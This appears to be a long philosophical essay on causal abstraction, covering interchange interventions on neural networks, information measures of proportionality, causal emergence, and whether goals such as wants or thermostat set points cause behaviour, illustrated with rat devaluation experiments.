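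The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the procedure agree. There are 16 possible inputs, so 256 combinations of an original input and a source for the swap. Here the network and the procedure agree on all 256. If we had guessed that a₁ alone records whether the first pair matches, they would agree on only 176, or 69 percent. The test can therefore count against a wrong hypothesis even when the network's ordinary answers are all correct.

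Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that an earlier search of a network trained on a similar task found the two comparisons spread across overlapping sets of neurons rather than in separate groups. But the expected procedure appeared after a rotation, which replaces individual neurons with weighted combinations of them. Researchers now commonly use distributed alignment search to learn the rotation that gives the best accuracy.

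A hypothesis about what a network computes may hold for only some inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. Up to the fourth of its twelve layers, they could locate each number separately, and by the eleventh they could locate only the complete sum. In between, the hypothesis that the network had added X and Y but not yet Z did better than hypotheses about the other partial sums, but it was only partly accurate. They concluded that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, and they got better results by describing it with different procedures for different inputs.

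The hypothesis that a layer contains whatever is needed to produce the sum X + Y + Z was perfectly accurate at every layer. But it doesn't specify the order in which the network adds the numbers. So we can't choose the best level of description by accuracy alone, since the least informative hypothesis may score highest.

### When almost any procedure fits

A rotation is a restricted kind of map. If we allow any map at all, almost every procedure fits almost every network, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

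- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs lead to different internal states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the steps of the procedure to fit into it in the right order.
- The network gives the same answers as the procedure when nobody intervenes.

The theorem holds roughly because every input leaves a distinct trace in each layer. A complicated enough map can identify the input from that trace, compute what the procedure would do with it, and select an internal state that produces the required output, so the map carries out the procedure instead of the network.

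Sutter and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. On a matching task like the one above, flexible maps reached more than 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks with random settings. They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The maps reached almost perfect accuracy on untrained models that could not do the task. The problem therefore extends beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

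This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to identify the right higher-level description by interventions alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements every procedure that fits it under some map. Such a map meets interventionist standards, because it shows how to control the network in terms of the procedure. But they deny that every procedure a network implements helps to *explain* its behaviour. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the procedure above should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child can't, we were wrong about what the child had learned.

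Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Testing maps on new cases therefore seems to be a good way to expose at least some artificial ones, but someone still has to decide which new cases matter. Requiring maps to be simple would also help, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Philosophers faced a similar difficulty when they tried to exclude "red or tickled" as a cause of Sophie's pecking.

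### Counting bits

Arnaud Pocheville, Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz proposed in 2017 to measure causes with information theory. As *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* explains, their measure of proportionality is the average amount of information that interventions on the cause carry about the effect:

I = Σ P(do(c)) × P(e | do(c)) × log₂ [P(e | do(c)) / P(e)]

The sum runs over all values c of the cause and e of the effect, and P(e) is the overall probability of e given how often each intervention happens. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Pocheville and his co-authors also use this quantity to measure *specificity*, which is roughly how finely someone could control the effect through the cause. If every value of the cause has some chance of being chosen, the quantity is greater than zero exactly when some intervention on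 the cause would change the probability of the effect.

Suppose we show Sophie one of eight equally likely shades, two of which, scarlet and crimson, are red. She pecks at a quarter of the cards. Before we know anything about the card, our uncertainty about whether she will peck is

−(1/4) log₂(1/4) − (3/4) log₂(3/4) = 0.81 bits.

Learning whether the card is red removes all of this uncertainty, and so does learning its exact shade. Learning whether it is scarlet removes less. She pecks if it is scarlet, but if it is not, there is still a 1 in 7 chance that it is crimson, which leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty. The card is not scarlet 7/8 of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.52 bits, and learning whether it is scarlet removes only 0.81 − 0.52 = 0.29 bits.

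| Cause variable | Bits about pecking | Bits needed to specify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet or not | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| red or not | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| exact shade | 0.81 | 3 |

The measure correctly gives "red or not" a higher value than "scarlet or not", but it does not give it a higher value than the exact shade. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* makes the same point about Woodward's mature view. On that view, if a light can be controlled either by a switch or by a dial with ten positions, five of which turn it on, the switch and the dial are both maximally proportional causes of the light.

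To prefer red, we have to penalise detail. For example, we could subtract λ times the last column from the middle one. If λ is 0.1, "red or not" scores 0.73, the exact shade 0.51 and "scarlet or not" 0.24. "Red or not" scores higher than every other way of grouping the shades for any λ between 0 and 1, because no variable can carry more than 0.81 bits about pecking, or more bits about pecking than it takes to specify the variable's value. If λ is above 1, saying nothing about the card scores highest.

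The scores also depend on how often each card appears. If half the cards shown are scarlet and half are blue, "scarlet or not" and "red or not" both carry one bit. A causal model does not normally include the probability of each intervention, so the user has to add it.

### What is the extra detail worth?

When Sophie's pecking is less predictable, a penalty for detail can favour a variable that leaves out some of what makes a difference. David Kinney (2019) proposes one way to decide when this is reasonable, which is to value detail by what a person would pay for it. The person has a set of possible actions and a utility for each combination of action and effect. We compare their expected utility given the coarse information with their expected utility given the fine information.

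Suppose scarlet now makes Sophie peck 95 percent of the time and crimson 65 percent, and she never pecks at the other six shades. A visitor wins £1 for correctly predicting whether she will peck. The exact shade carries slightly more information than "red or not", 0.57 bits rather than 0.54. But the visitor should predict a peck for either shade of red and no peck for anything else, so the exact shade never changes the prediction. Either kind of information raises the visitor's expected winnings from 80p to 95p, so knowing the exact shade is worth no more than knowing whether it is red.

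If crimson made the pigeon peck only 40 percent of the time, the visitor should predict a peck for scarlet but not for crimson. Knowing the exact shade would then be worth 2.5p more than knowing whether the card is red. So the best level of description depends on the bet as well as on how the pigeon behaves.

Woodward finds it plausible that people often make such trade-offs, but doubts there is a single correct way to make them. He separates trade-offs between aims that many reasoners share, such as wanting a claim to apply in many situations, from those that reflect a person's limited memory or time. It would be an important discovery if people made similar trade-offs. If they don't, he thinks saying that each person maximises some utility function tells us little. The same doubt applies to λ, since nothing about Sophie determines its value.

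### Can a coarse description carry more information than a fine one?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and argues that a higher level can have more causal power than the level below it. He calls this causal emergence. His original measure, effective information, is the same quantity as before, calculated with every state of the system equally likely to be chosen and the system's next state as the effect.

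Take a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. From D it always stays in D. If we choose each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so our uncertainty is 2 bits. Learning that we chose D removes all of it, but learning that we chose A, B or C leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The effective information is therefore

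2 − (3/4 × 1.58) = 0.81 bits.

If we merge A, B and C into one state, the system has two states, and each always leads to itself. If we put the system in each state half of the time, the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel concludes that the coarse description captures more of the system's causal structure, because it removes noise.

However, the two calculations use different experiments, because we choose D a quarter of the time in the first and half of the time in the second. If we keep D at a quarter, the coarse description also carries 0.81 bits. If we choose D half of the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the fine description also carries 1 bit. So the whole gain comes from the change in probabilities. Hoel has compared choosing a level to choosing an efficient code for sending messages over a noisy channel. On that view the change is deliberate, because the coarse description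 makes good use of what the system can transmit. This shows that the coarse description is an efficient way to control the system, but an experimenter could get the same efficiency from the fine description by choosing D half of the time.

Frederick Eberhardt, who also worked on the grouping method, and Lin Lin Lee criticised the theory in 2022. They argued that the equal probabilities come from outside the system, and that Hoel's averaging can merge states with different effects, which makes interventions on the merged state ambiguous. This happens in our example if C instead leads to D one time in ten, and otherwise to A, B or C with equal probability. The effective information is then 0.73 bits for the fine description and 0.89 bits for the coarse one, if we average over A, B and C equally. The coarse description still has more effective information, although "put the system in A, B or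 C" no longer has a single effect. Chalupka and colleagues' rule would keep C separate. Eberhardt and Lee also showed that the result can depend on whether a variable is left out before or after coarsening.

Joe Dewhurst argued in 2021 that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence. We may learn more from an intervention when we describe it coarsely, but it doesn't follow that the higher level has causal powers of its own. The four-state example supports him, because nothing in the system changes when we merge three of its states.

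Hoel revised the theory in 2025. Instead of looking for one winning level, he now divides the system's causal workings among its levels. He scores each level by how reliably its states determine what follows and by how distinct their effects are, and credits it with what it adds to the levels below. If we again make all the states at each level equally likely, this score is the effective information divided by the most it could be:

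| Description | Effective information | Maximum | Score | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A or B, C, D | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| A or B or C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

This avoids having to say that all the causation happens at one level. It also partly answers the complaint about changing the probabilities. Even if we choose D a quarter of the time at both levels, the coarse description carries 0.81 bits out of a possible 0.81, while the fine one carries 0.81 out of a possible 2. But dividing by the maximum is another way of penalising detail. A critic like Dewhurst can reply that a description with less unnecessary detail is better for us, but that this doesn't give the higher level any extra causal power.

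### What the user has to supply

| Method | The effect | The permitted interventions | Their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by effects | measured in fine detail, then grouped | any fine-grained state of the cause | not needed for the definition |
| Agreement between models | part of the proposed coarse model | those that the map can translate | needed only to score partial agreement |
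| Bits about the effect | chosen in advance | any value of the cause variable | needed |
| Value of detail | chosen in advance, with actions and utilities | any value of the cause variable | needed |
| Effective information | the system's next state | any state at the chosen level | equal for all states |

Grouping by effects requires the fewest choices and comes closest to discovering a level rather than testing one. It still needs measurements fine enough to separate states with different effects, and a set of outcomes to measure. The choice of outcomes could determine whether anything like a want appears among the groups of an animal's neural states. Many different neural states may fall into one group if we record only whether the animal walks to its bowl, but into hundreds if we also record how fast it walks and which foot it moves first.

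## What would have to be true for a goal to be a cause of behaviour?

Suppose a dog walks to its bowl at six o'clock and starts eating a minute later. We say that it walked there in order to eat, but the eating can't have caused the walking, because the walking came first. If someone had emptied the bowl while the dog was crossing the kitchen, the dog would not have eaten, but it would already have set off. If someone had given it a large meal at half past five, it would probably have stayed in its basket. So if a goal caused the walk, the goal was something about the dog before it moved, rather than the future meal.

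### Representations, settings and patterns

Apart from the future outcome, people use the word "goal" for at least three things:

- A representation, which is an internal state that stands for the outcome. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, follows a long tradition when he defines a desire as a representation of a target state.
- A setting, which fixes the outcome that a system pursues, whether or not it represents that outcome. The dial on a thermostat is an example.
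- A pattern in the behaviour itself. The dog ends up at its food wherever it starts from, and goes round any chair in its way.

The same system can have the representation, the setting and the pattern of behaviour. If a state of the dog's brain stands for food and also makes the dog look for food rather than water, it is both a representation and a setting, and the dog's behaviour will normally show the pattern too. But a system may have a setting without a representation. A thermostat's dial sets the temperature of a room, although it is doubtful that its position represents anything to the thermostat.

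### Why a pattern can't cause the behaviour that makes it up

Suppose we watch the dog ten times, with the bowl in a different place each time, and say that it has the goal of reaching food if it gets to the bowl at least nine times. Let G be whether it has the goal in this sense. G can't have caused the ten walks. An intervention on G would have to change the walks by changing G, but G is only a summary of the walks, so we can change it only by changing them first. We can't, for example, set G to *yes* and leave the dog in its basket on all ten occasions. G and the walks therefore fail Woodward's requirement that any value of a cause could occur with any value of its effect. For the same reason, a cricketer's batting average for a season doesn't cause the runs he scored in it.

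This argument applies only to the behaviour that makes up the pattern. The first nine walks are distinct from the tenth, since a dog that has gone to its bowl nine times could still ignore it the tenth time. The nine walks could cause the tenth by forming a habit. But the habit would have to last from one walk to the next, so it would be a state of the dog and not just a pattern in what it had done.

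We could also include in the pattern what the dog *would* do in situations that never arise. The goal is then a disposition, which the dog has even when it is asleep. A disposition is closer to a cause, but if "the goal" just means "whatever makes the dog go to food", it faces Beebee's objection to mental states that we define by their effects. We need a way to identify the goal without mentioning the behaviour we want to explain.

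Research on goal-directed behaviour can easily confuse a goal's causing behaviour with the behaviour's fitting the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises accounts in which a goal causes the behaviour associated with having it, yet researchers attribute the goal by checking how well the behaviour fits it. Researchers can legitimately detect a cause by its effects, as a doctor does when she infers an infection from a fever. The problem arises only if having the goal is nothing more than behaving in a way that fits it.

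### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real patterns. We find them by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that he sometimes extends this treatment to a thermostat.

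In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a picture of 900 black and white dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Sending someone an exact copy dot by dot takes 900 bits. But if the dots form five black bars with some stray dots, we can send a shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88". For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found it.

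His example of a more complicated pattern comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a single rule about how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. Anyone who applied the rule could predict the computer's next move perfectly, but would have to track trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who treats the grid as a chess player can predict the move by looking for a good one. That prediction is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

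Dennett thinks we predict people in the same way, and that their beliefs and desires need not match separate structures in the brain. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents them.

An interpretationist thinks that having a goal is a matter of being interpretable in this way, and can therefore accept that a goal doesn't cause the behaviour that makes it up. On this view, the goal is real because it supports prediction, and it doesn't also have to be a separate cause.

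In a footnote, Dennett rejects the suggestion that his patterns have no causal powers. He compares a restaurant in New York with one in Tokyo, each with a sign reading "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York because more people there can read it, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. He concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, which experimenters can test by manipulating variables.

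The sign is a good example of a higher-level cause, but it doesn't show that the pattern in the dog's walks is a cause. The sign's meaning to passers-by is a distinct variable from how many of them come in, since they could understand the sign and stay outside. The dog's tendency to end up at its food is not distinct from its walks in this way. Dennett also describes talk of beliefs as an indirect measurement of how the brain and body are disposed to behave. If talk of goals works like this too, the cause is the state of the brain and body we are measuring.

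On Dennett's view, an intervention on a goal may also be ill-defined. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both predict her well over many years, but they go wrong on different occasions and disagree about some important decisions. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. If so, "change what Ella wants and leave everything else alone" has no definite meaning, because the two theories differ on what she wants now. List prefers a more realist version of the intentional stance, on which success in explaining something as an agent is evidence that it is one. He compares this success to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

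### A thermostat

A thermostat is simple enough for us to test a setting without having to decide what counts as a representation. Suppose that the temperature of a room changes each minute by

0.3 × H − 0.01 × (room − outside)

degrees, where H is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room is a little below the set point and off when it is a little above. The room then settles as follows:

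| Set point | Outside | Share of time heater is on | Room settles at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 20 |
| 20 | 11 | 30% | 20 |
| 23 | 5 | 60% | 23 |
| 20 | −13 | 100% | 17 |

The last row shows that the set point and the room's temperature are distinct. When it is −13 outside, the heater can't keep up, so the room stays at 17 however long we wait, even though the dial is still at 20.

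We can also intervene on the set point. Turning the dial from 20 to 23 warms the room by three degrees, and does so only by keeping the heater on longer. It doesn't change the weather or the heater's power. It does move the parts that realize the setting, but the amended definition of an intervention allows that.

The effect is also stable. When the weather changes from 5 degrees to 11, the heater runs less and the room stays at 20.

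A thermostat's hardware matters for some effects and not for others. In an old mechanical thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools until it closes a switch, and the dial changes how far it has to bend. A digital thermostat compares a sensor reading with a number in its memory. If set to 20 degrees, either one keeps the room at about that temperature. In Woodward's terms, the hardware is conditionally irrelevant to the average temperature, given the set point.

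But suppose the mechanical thermostat lets the temperature drift half a degree either side of the set point, and the digital one only a fifth of a degree. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room loses about 0.15 degrees a minute while the heater is off. The heater therefore stays off for about 6 minutes 40 seconds with the mechanical thermostat and about 2 minutes 40 seconds with the digital one. The set point explains why the room is at 20 rather than 23. To explain why the heater clicked on at a particular second, we also need to know how the thermostat works and when it last switched the heater off.

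Whether a thermostat's set point causes its behaviour depends on how we describe that behaviour. Similarly, a dog's desire for food may explain why it went to the bowl without explaining why it led with its left paw.

### A stone rolling downhill

A stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill also ends up in a predictable place from many different starting points, but it has nothing like a dial that sets where it stops. We can make it stop somewhere else by digging a hole or building a wall, but this changes the hill rather than anything in the stone.

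Looking for a setting avoids a problem with tests that consider only behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone in a maze with some cheese. The stone can't move, so doing nothing is the best it can do to reach the cheese, and someone testing it carelessly might conclude that it was trying as hard as it could. They acknowledge that one existing measure may already exclude this case, because under that measure nothing can be directed towards an outcome it can't affect. Looking for a setting excludes the stone for a simpler reason, because the stone has no part we could adjust to make it "want" bread.

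A marble in a bowl makes the contrast less sharp. The marble returns to the lowest point whichever way we push it, and we can move the lowest point by bending the bowl. If we count the marble and the bowl as one system, the shape of the bowl looks rather like a setting, and by (M*) it is a cause of where the marble comes to rest. So passing the interventionist tests shows that something is a cause, but not that it is a goal. The marble has no choice of means, and the thermostat has little. A cold person can turn up the heating, shut the window or put on a jumper, depending on what they believe will work.

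### Wants work together with beliefs

This dependence on belief makes wants harder to test than set points. Suppose the dog has a bowl of food and a bowl of water, one on its left and one on its right.

| What the dog wants | Where it believes the food is | Which way it goes |
|---|---|---|
| food | left | left |
| food | right | right |
| water | left | right |
| water | right | left |

If we hold the dog's belief fixed and change what it wants, the dog goes the other way, so the want makes a difference whichever belief it has. But changing the want from water to food sends the dog left if it believes the food is on the left, and right if it believes the food is on the right. Suppose we test a hundred dogs, half with each belief. Fifty will go left whether we make them all hungry or all thirsty. An experimenter who recorded only the direction and didn't know the dogs' beliefs would conclude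 that wanting food makes no difference.

The effect reappears if the experimenter records whether each dog goes to the bowl where it believes the food is. All the hungry dogs do this and none of the thirsty ones do. So a want can have a stable effect even when beliefs vary, provided we describe the effect relative to those beliefs. The effect may still be unstable when abilities vary. A dog with a broken leg may whine instead of walking, just as the thermostat can't keep the room at 20 when it is −13 outside.

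We can't keep making the effect more stable by describing it more loosely. "Tries to get food" would cover both walking and whining, but trying to get food partly means acting on a want for it, so the cause and effect would no longer be distinct.

A similar point applies to an example from List. He says that his intention to vote "yes" in a committee is the difference-making cause of his raising his arm, because it meets the presence and absence conditions. But if he had believed that members voted "yes" by keeping their hands down, the same intention would have kept his arm on the table. So the situations that count as similar must be ones in which he also has similar beliefs.

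An intervention on a want must also not change the relevant beliefs. If we satisfy the dog's hunger by feeding it from the left-hand bowl, we may also teach it where the food is. Feeding it by hand in another room would be better.

### Which goal does the mouse have?

A want must also be specific enough for an experimenter to know what would count as changing it. Rajcic and Søgaard ask what a mouse wants when it runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. It could want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A description of a goal can always include one more condition. For example, a tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

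Interventions can settle some of these questions. We can swap the cheese for another piece, or for cream cheese, or put bread in the other arm of the maze. If the mouse runs to any cheese but ignores bread, "that piece of cheese" is too specific, as "scarlet" was for Sophie, and "food" is too general. Some descriptions will always differ only in situations nobody has tried, such as whether the mouse would run for cheese that it couldn't eat until tomorrow. Someone has to decide which of these situations matter, but the choice of description isn't entirely up to us, because whether the mouse runs to the bread doesn't depend on which model we choose.

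Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other there, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that is wandering at random. If the goal is a pattern in behaviour, it is unclear how the two mice could differ. If it is an internal state, one mouse can have it and the other lack it, and we could find out which mouse has it by putting the cheese back.

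### Changing a want through the brain

Direct brain stimulation sometimes changes what people want. Roskies (2015), in *Agency and intervention*, discusses "Mr. B.", whose doctors treated his obsessive compulsive disorder with an electrode deep in his brain. He had previously enjoyed many kinds of music, but under stimulation he wanted to listen only to Johnny Cash. The preference disappeared when the stimulator stopped working. Other patients have developed a passion for gambling.

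These cases show that an electrical current can change what people want and what they do. They are weaker evidence that the first change causes the second. The electrode affects a region of highly connected tissue, and Roskies reports that scientists don't even know whether it activates or suppresses the neurons around it. Mr. B. also felt more confident, calm and assertive, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II". He may have played Johnny Cash because he wanted to hear him, but the stimulation could also have affected his choice of music in other ways.

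The case reports fit our ordinary vocabulary of beliefs and desires very well. Roskies worries that this may be because doctors use that vocabulary to decide what to notice and write down, rather than because it is accurate. She suggests a shared database and better questionnaires, which might reveal effects that don't fit the usual categories. Until then, the description "the stimulation changed his desire" partly reflects the vocabulary the doctors already used.

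Roskies also imagines a man called Harry, who has a break in the neural circuit between deciding and acting. A neuroscientist detects the signal on one side of the break and sends a pulse to the other side, so that Harry does what he decides to do. Roskies thinks that this restores his agency. The intervention changes the route from the decision to the movement, not the realizer of the decision, but it illustrates how action could still depend on decision after a large physical change. Roskies points out that real brain stimulation doesn't seem to work by simply reconnecting circuits, so we can't treat the patients as examples like Harry's case.

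### Do goals control behaviour better than neurons do?

John Campbell argues that psychological states are causes because they are the *control variables* for what people do. Roskies, in a definition that List quotes, calls these "parameters which, when changed, lead to systematic changes in other variables". The volume knob on a radio is a good example. A listener's account of a talk that Campbell gave in Oxford, *campbell's causal control criteria* (2009), mentions several marks of such a variable:

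- It has no needless redundancy.
- Its values map completely onto those of the effect.
- It shows a dose response, so that turning the knob further makes the radio louder.
- The relation between it and the effect is easy to compute.

The exact state of every electron in the radio also determines the volume, but it meets few of these conditions. Campbell thinks wants and intentions are like the knob and detailed brain states are like the electrons. He accepts that the psychological level depends on the physical one, but claims that the physical level contains no control variables for the actions that interest us.

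That last claim seems too strong. One physical candidate is the average firing rate in the monkey study that List and Menzies discuss. Another is the strength of the current in a patient's electrode. Roskies describes a man with Tourette's syndrome who crouched in a corner and spoke like a frightened child when his doctors increased the current, and who recovered when they reduced it.

The listener at Campbell's talk reports a more basic objection, that Campbell draws a conclusion about causation from what human beings find it satisfying to explain. One of Campbell's criteria, that the relation be easy to compute, does invite this objection. Ease depends on who is computing, and a being that could follow every neuron might find the neural variables just as convenient. The listener suggests replying that our concept of a cause was never independent of our explanations, so the burden of proof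 is on anyone who wants an independent concept. This may be right about the word "cause", but anyone who replies this way gives up on showing that goals have a causal status that neurons lack.

The other criteria are less vulnerable. Whether the volume rises steadily as the knob turns is a fact about the radio, just as whether a hungrier dog runs faster is a fact about the dog. Campbell's account therefore gives good support to the claim that goals can control behaviour, but much weaker support to the claim that *only* goals and other psychological states can.

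List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, draws a similar conclusion from how scientists explain behaviour. He asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross, and both do. We can easily state what the two journeys have in common by saying that each driver understood where List wanted to go and intended to take him there. It would be extremely hard to do this by describing the drivers' neurons and the movements of their cars.

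List generalises this into an argument with two premises. The first is that our best explanations of human behaviour must treat people as agents with goals. The second is that we have good reason to think something is real if our best explanations require it and it is compatible with the rest of science. On this argument, agency is real in the way that unemployment is, although neither appears in particle physics. List accepts that the conclusion is provisional, because a better science might explain behaviour without goals.

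The weak point in List's argument is the claim that goals are indispensable, which may be true only for creatures with limited memories and computers. List can't use proportionality to show otherwise, given Franklin-Hall's objection to it. But he can defend goals as causes without showing that they are indispensable to everyone. If the drivers would have gone elsewhere had they intended to, and would have gone to the same stations had their neurons been slightly different, those facts don't depend on our limitations. We may need goals to explain behaviour because we can't track every neuron, but they are useful to us only because behaviour depends on them in a fairly simple way.

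List also appeals to downward exclusion, but his argument for the reality of goals would work just as well without it.

### Why the dog is wired as it is

In the 1980s, Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause to answer the objection that a brain state could move the dog's legs whatever it was about, so that its being a want for *food* plays no part. A *triggering* cause sets off a process, while a *structuring* cause explains why that trigger leads to that result. When a room cools and the heater comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician who connected the thermostat to the heater, rather than to some other device, is a structuring cause.

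Learning can wire an animal to respond to a stimulus in a particular way. Suppose a hungry dog has often found food by going to the kitchen when a tin rattles, and this has strengthened the connection in its brain between the sound and the walk. Tonight's rattle triggers tonight's walk, while the food found on past walks explains why the dog is wired to respond this way. Outcomes can therefore help explain the behaviour, because the relevant outcomes are past meals, not the future one. *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions* uses this distinction between what triggers a behaviour and what explains the wiring to argue that physical and mental explanations can complement each other instead of competing.

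The most serious difficulty is that the dog's past seems to make no difference to tonight's walk beyond its effect on the dog's present wiring. Imagine an exact physical copy of the dog that came into existence by chance a minute ago. It has never eaten anything or heard a tin, but it would walk to the kitchen just as the real dog does, because it has the same wiring.

The history can still be a cause, as the load could in the case of the bent beam. But Dretske has explained how the dog came to have a state that sends it towards food, not what that state contributes to its behaviour tonight. To explain tonight's walk, an interventionist would look for something that can change now, such as the dog's hunger. A thermostat's dial is useful for the same reason, since we can turn it without having an electrician change the wiring.

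### Can a goal explain behaviour without causing it?

Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology, gives the outcome a larger role. In a line from 2015 that the John Templeton Foundation (2023) quotes, he calls organisms "fundamentally purposive entities" and complains of biologists' aversion to purpose. On his view, a goal explains the behaviour that brings it about, but the explanation is not causal. Walking to the bowl causes the dog to eat, and the fact that the dog's behaviour is directed at eating explains why it walks there. This explanation relies on the fact that an organism with a different goal would have done whatever led to that goal instead. The same idea could also apply to a white blood cell that changes direction as it pursues a bacterium, without assuming that the cell represents anything.

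Walsh is right that such explanations answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions, as Woodward requires of an explanation. If the goal had been a room at 23 degrees, the heater would have been on for 60 percent of the time instead of 50. But this seems to be true only because of the dial. Someone has to turn the dial to make 23 degrees the goal, and turning it changes what the heater does long before the room gets any warmer. We can then explain the heater's behaviour by the set point, an ordinary cause that is already in place when the behaviour occurs, and it is unclear what the goal adds as a separate, non-causal explanation.

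Walsh could reply that many different mechanisms could direct a system at 23 degrees, and that they share the goal. But the set point has the same advantage, since a mechanical thermostat and a digital one can share it. The set point also explains failures more naturally. When it is −13 outside, the heater runs all the time because the dial is at 20, although the room never gets above 17.

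## What happens when experimenters change what an animal or a person wants?

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever sets off the movement directly, since food has so often followed that movement in the past. In the second case, how much the rat wants the food today makes no difference. To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter has to change what the rat wants without changing anything else that affects the pressing, as Woodward's conditions on an intervention require. Psychologists have had a method that comes close to this since 1981.

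### Making a food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They also gave the rats a second kind of food whether or not they pressed. Then they used an injection that causes illness to make some of the rats averse to the pellets and the others averse to the free food. When they let the rats press the lever again, but delivered no food, the rats averse to the pellets pressed less than the others.

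The comparison group matters because illness might make a rat sluggish or put it off food in general, and either would reduce pressing by some route other than the want for pellets. But both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two were about equally strong. The difference in pressing therefore depended on *which* food had become unpleasant. In the second of the two experiments, the foods alternated within every session, so the free food was as much a part of the rats' experience of the test box as the pellets were.

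Testing without food also matters, because pellets arriving during the test could have taught the rats that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Pressing would then have declined even if it had started as an automatic response to the lever. Without food, a rat has to combine two things it learned earlier: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are unpleasant. Psychologists call testing without food "testing in extinction" and the whole procedure "outcome devaluation".

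### A changed goal or a changed reaction to the food?

Animals also react directly to food and to things close to it. Illness might spoil that reaction without changing any goal, and the rat might then press less simply because the lever is near the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, separated the two explanations by making rats perform two actions in sequence. Sixteen thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever to get a drink. (Half did it in the opposite order, but the results were the same for the purposes of the argument, so we can stick with the chain first.)

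After one session with sucrose solution to drink, eight of the rats got the injection immediately and connected their illness with the sucrose. The other eight got it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. The next day, with nothing to drink, the first group pressed the lever less than the second group but pulled the chain just as often. When the sucrose returned in a later session, the first group soon cut back on both actions, so a test with sucrose present would have hidden the difference between the two actions.

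In a second experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately. Some then tasted the sucrose again, and others drank water. The rats that had tasted the sucrose pulled the chain less in the test that followed, but the tasting had no effect on how often they pressed the lever.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that the two actions have different causes. The action closest to the drink depends on a conditioned reaction of the kind Pavlov studied, which illness changes straight away. The earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned to place on sucrose, which the rat revises only after tasting the sucrose and finding it unpleasant. Chain pulling is therefore better evidence than lever pressing that a goal can cause behaviour. In the second experiment, every rat received the same injection, and only what the rats drank afterwards differed.

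Robert Rescorla found in the 1990s that rats sometimes cut back on an action after illness without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that in their earlier experiments a rat had to push a panel to reach its reward after pressing the lever, whereas Rescorla's rats did not have to. The actions of Rescorla's rats may have been close enough to the food for the conditioned reaction to affect those actions. This explanation came after Rescorla's results, but the experiments with the chain and lever support it.

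Hunger works in a similar way. In a 1995 experiment that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats that had eaten their fill performed the last action before the food less often, but not the earlier one. They cut back on the earlier action only if they had previously eaten the food pellets while full. So changing an animal's hunger does not automatically change how much it values a particular food. A large meal may keep a dog in its basket only if the dog has learned what its food is like when it isn't hungry.

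Illness and a full stomach make food less attractive in very different ways, but they produce the same pattern of results. This is also some evidence that value has a stable effect. Woodward's stricter criterion, (M**), requires the effect to be the same however the change comes about. Results from two methods don't show that this holds for every method, and both may work by producing the same state in the brain.

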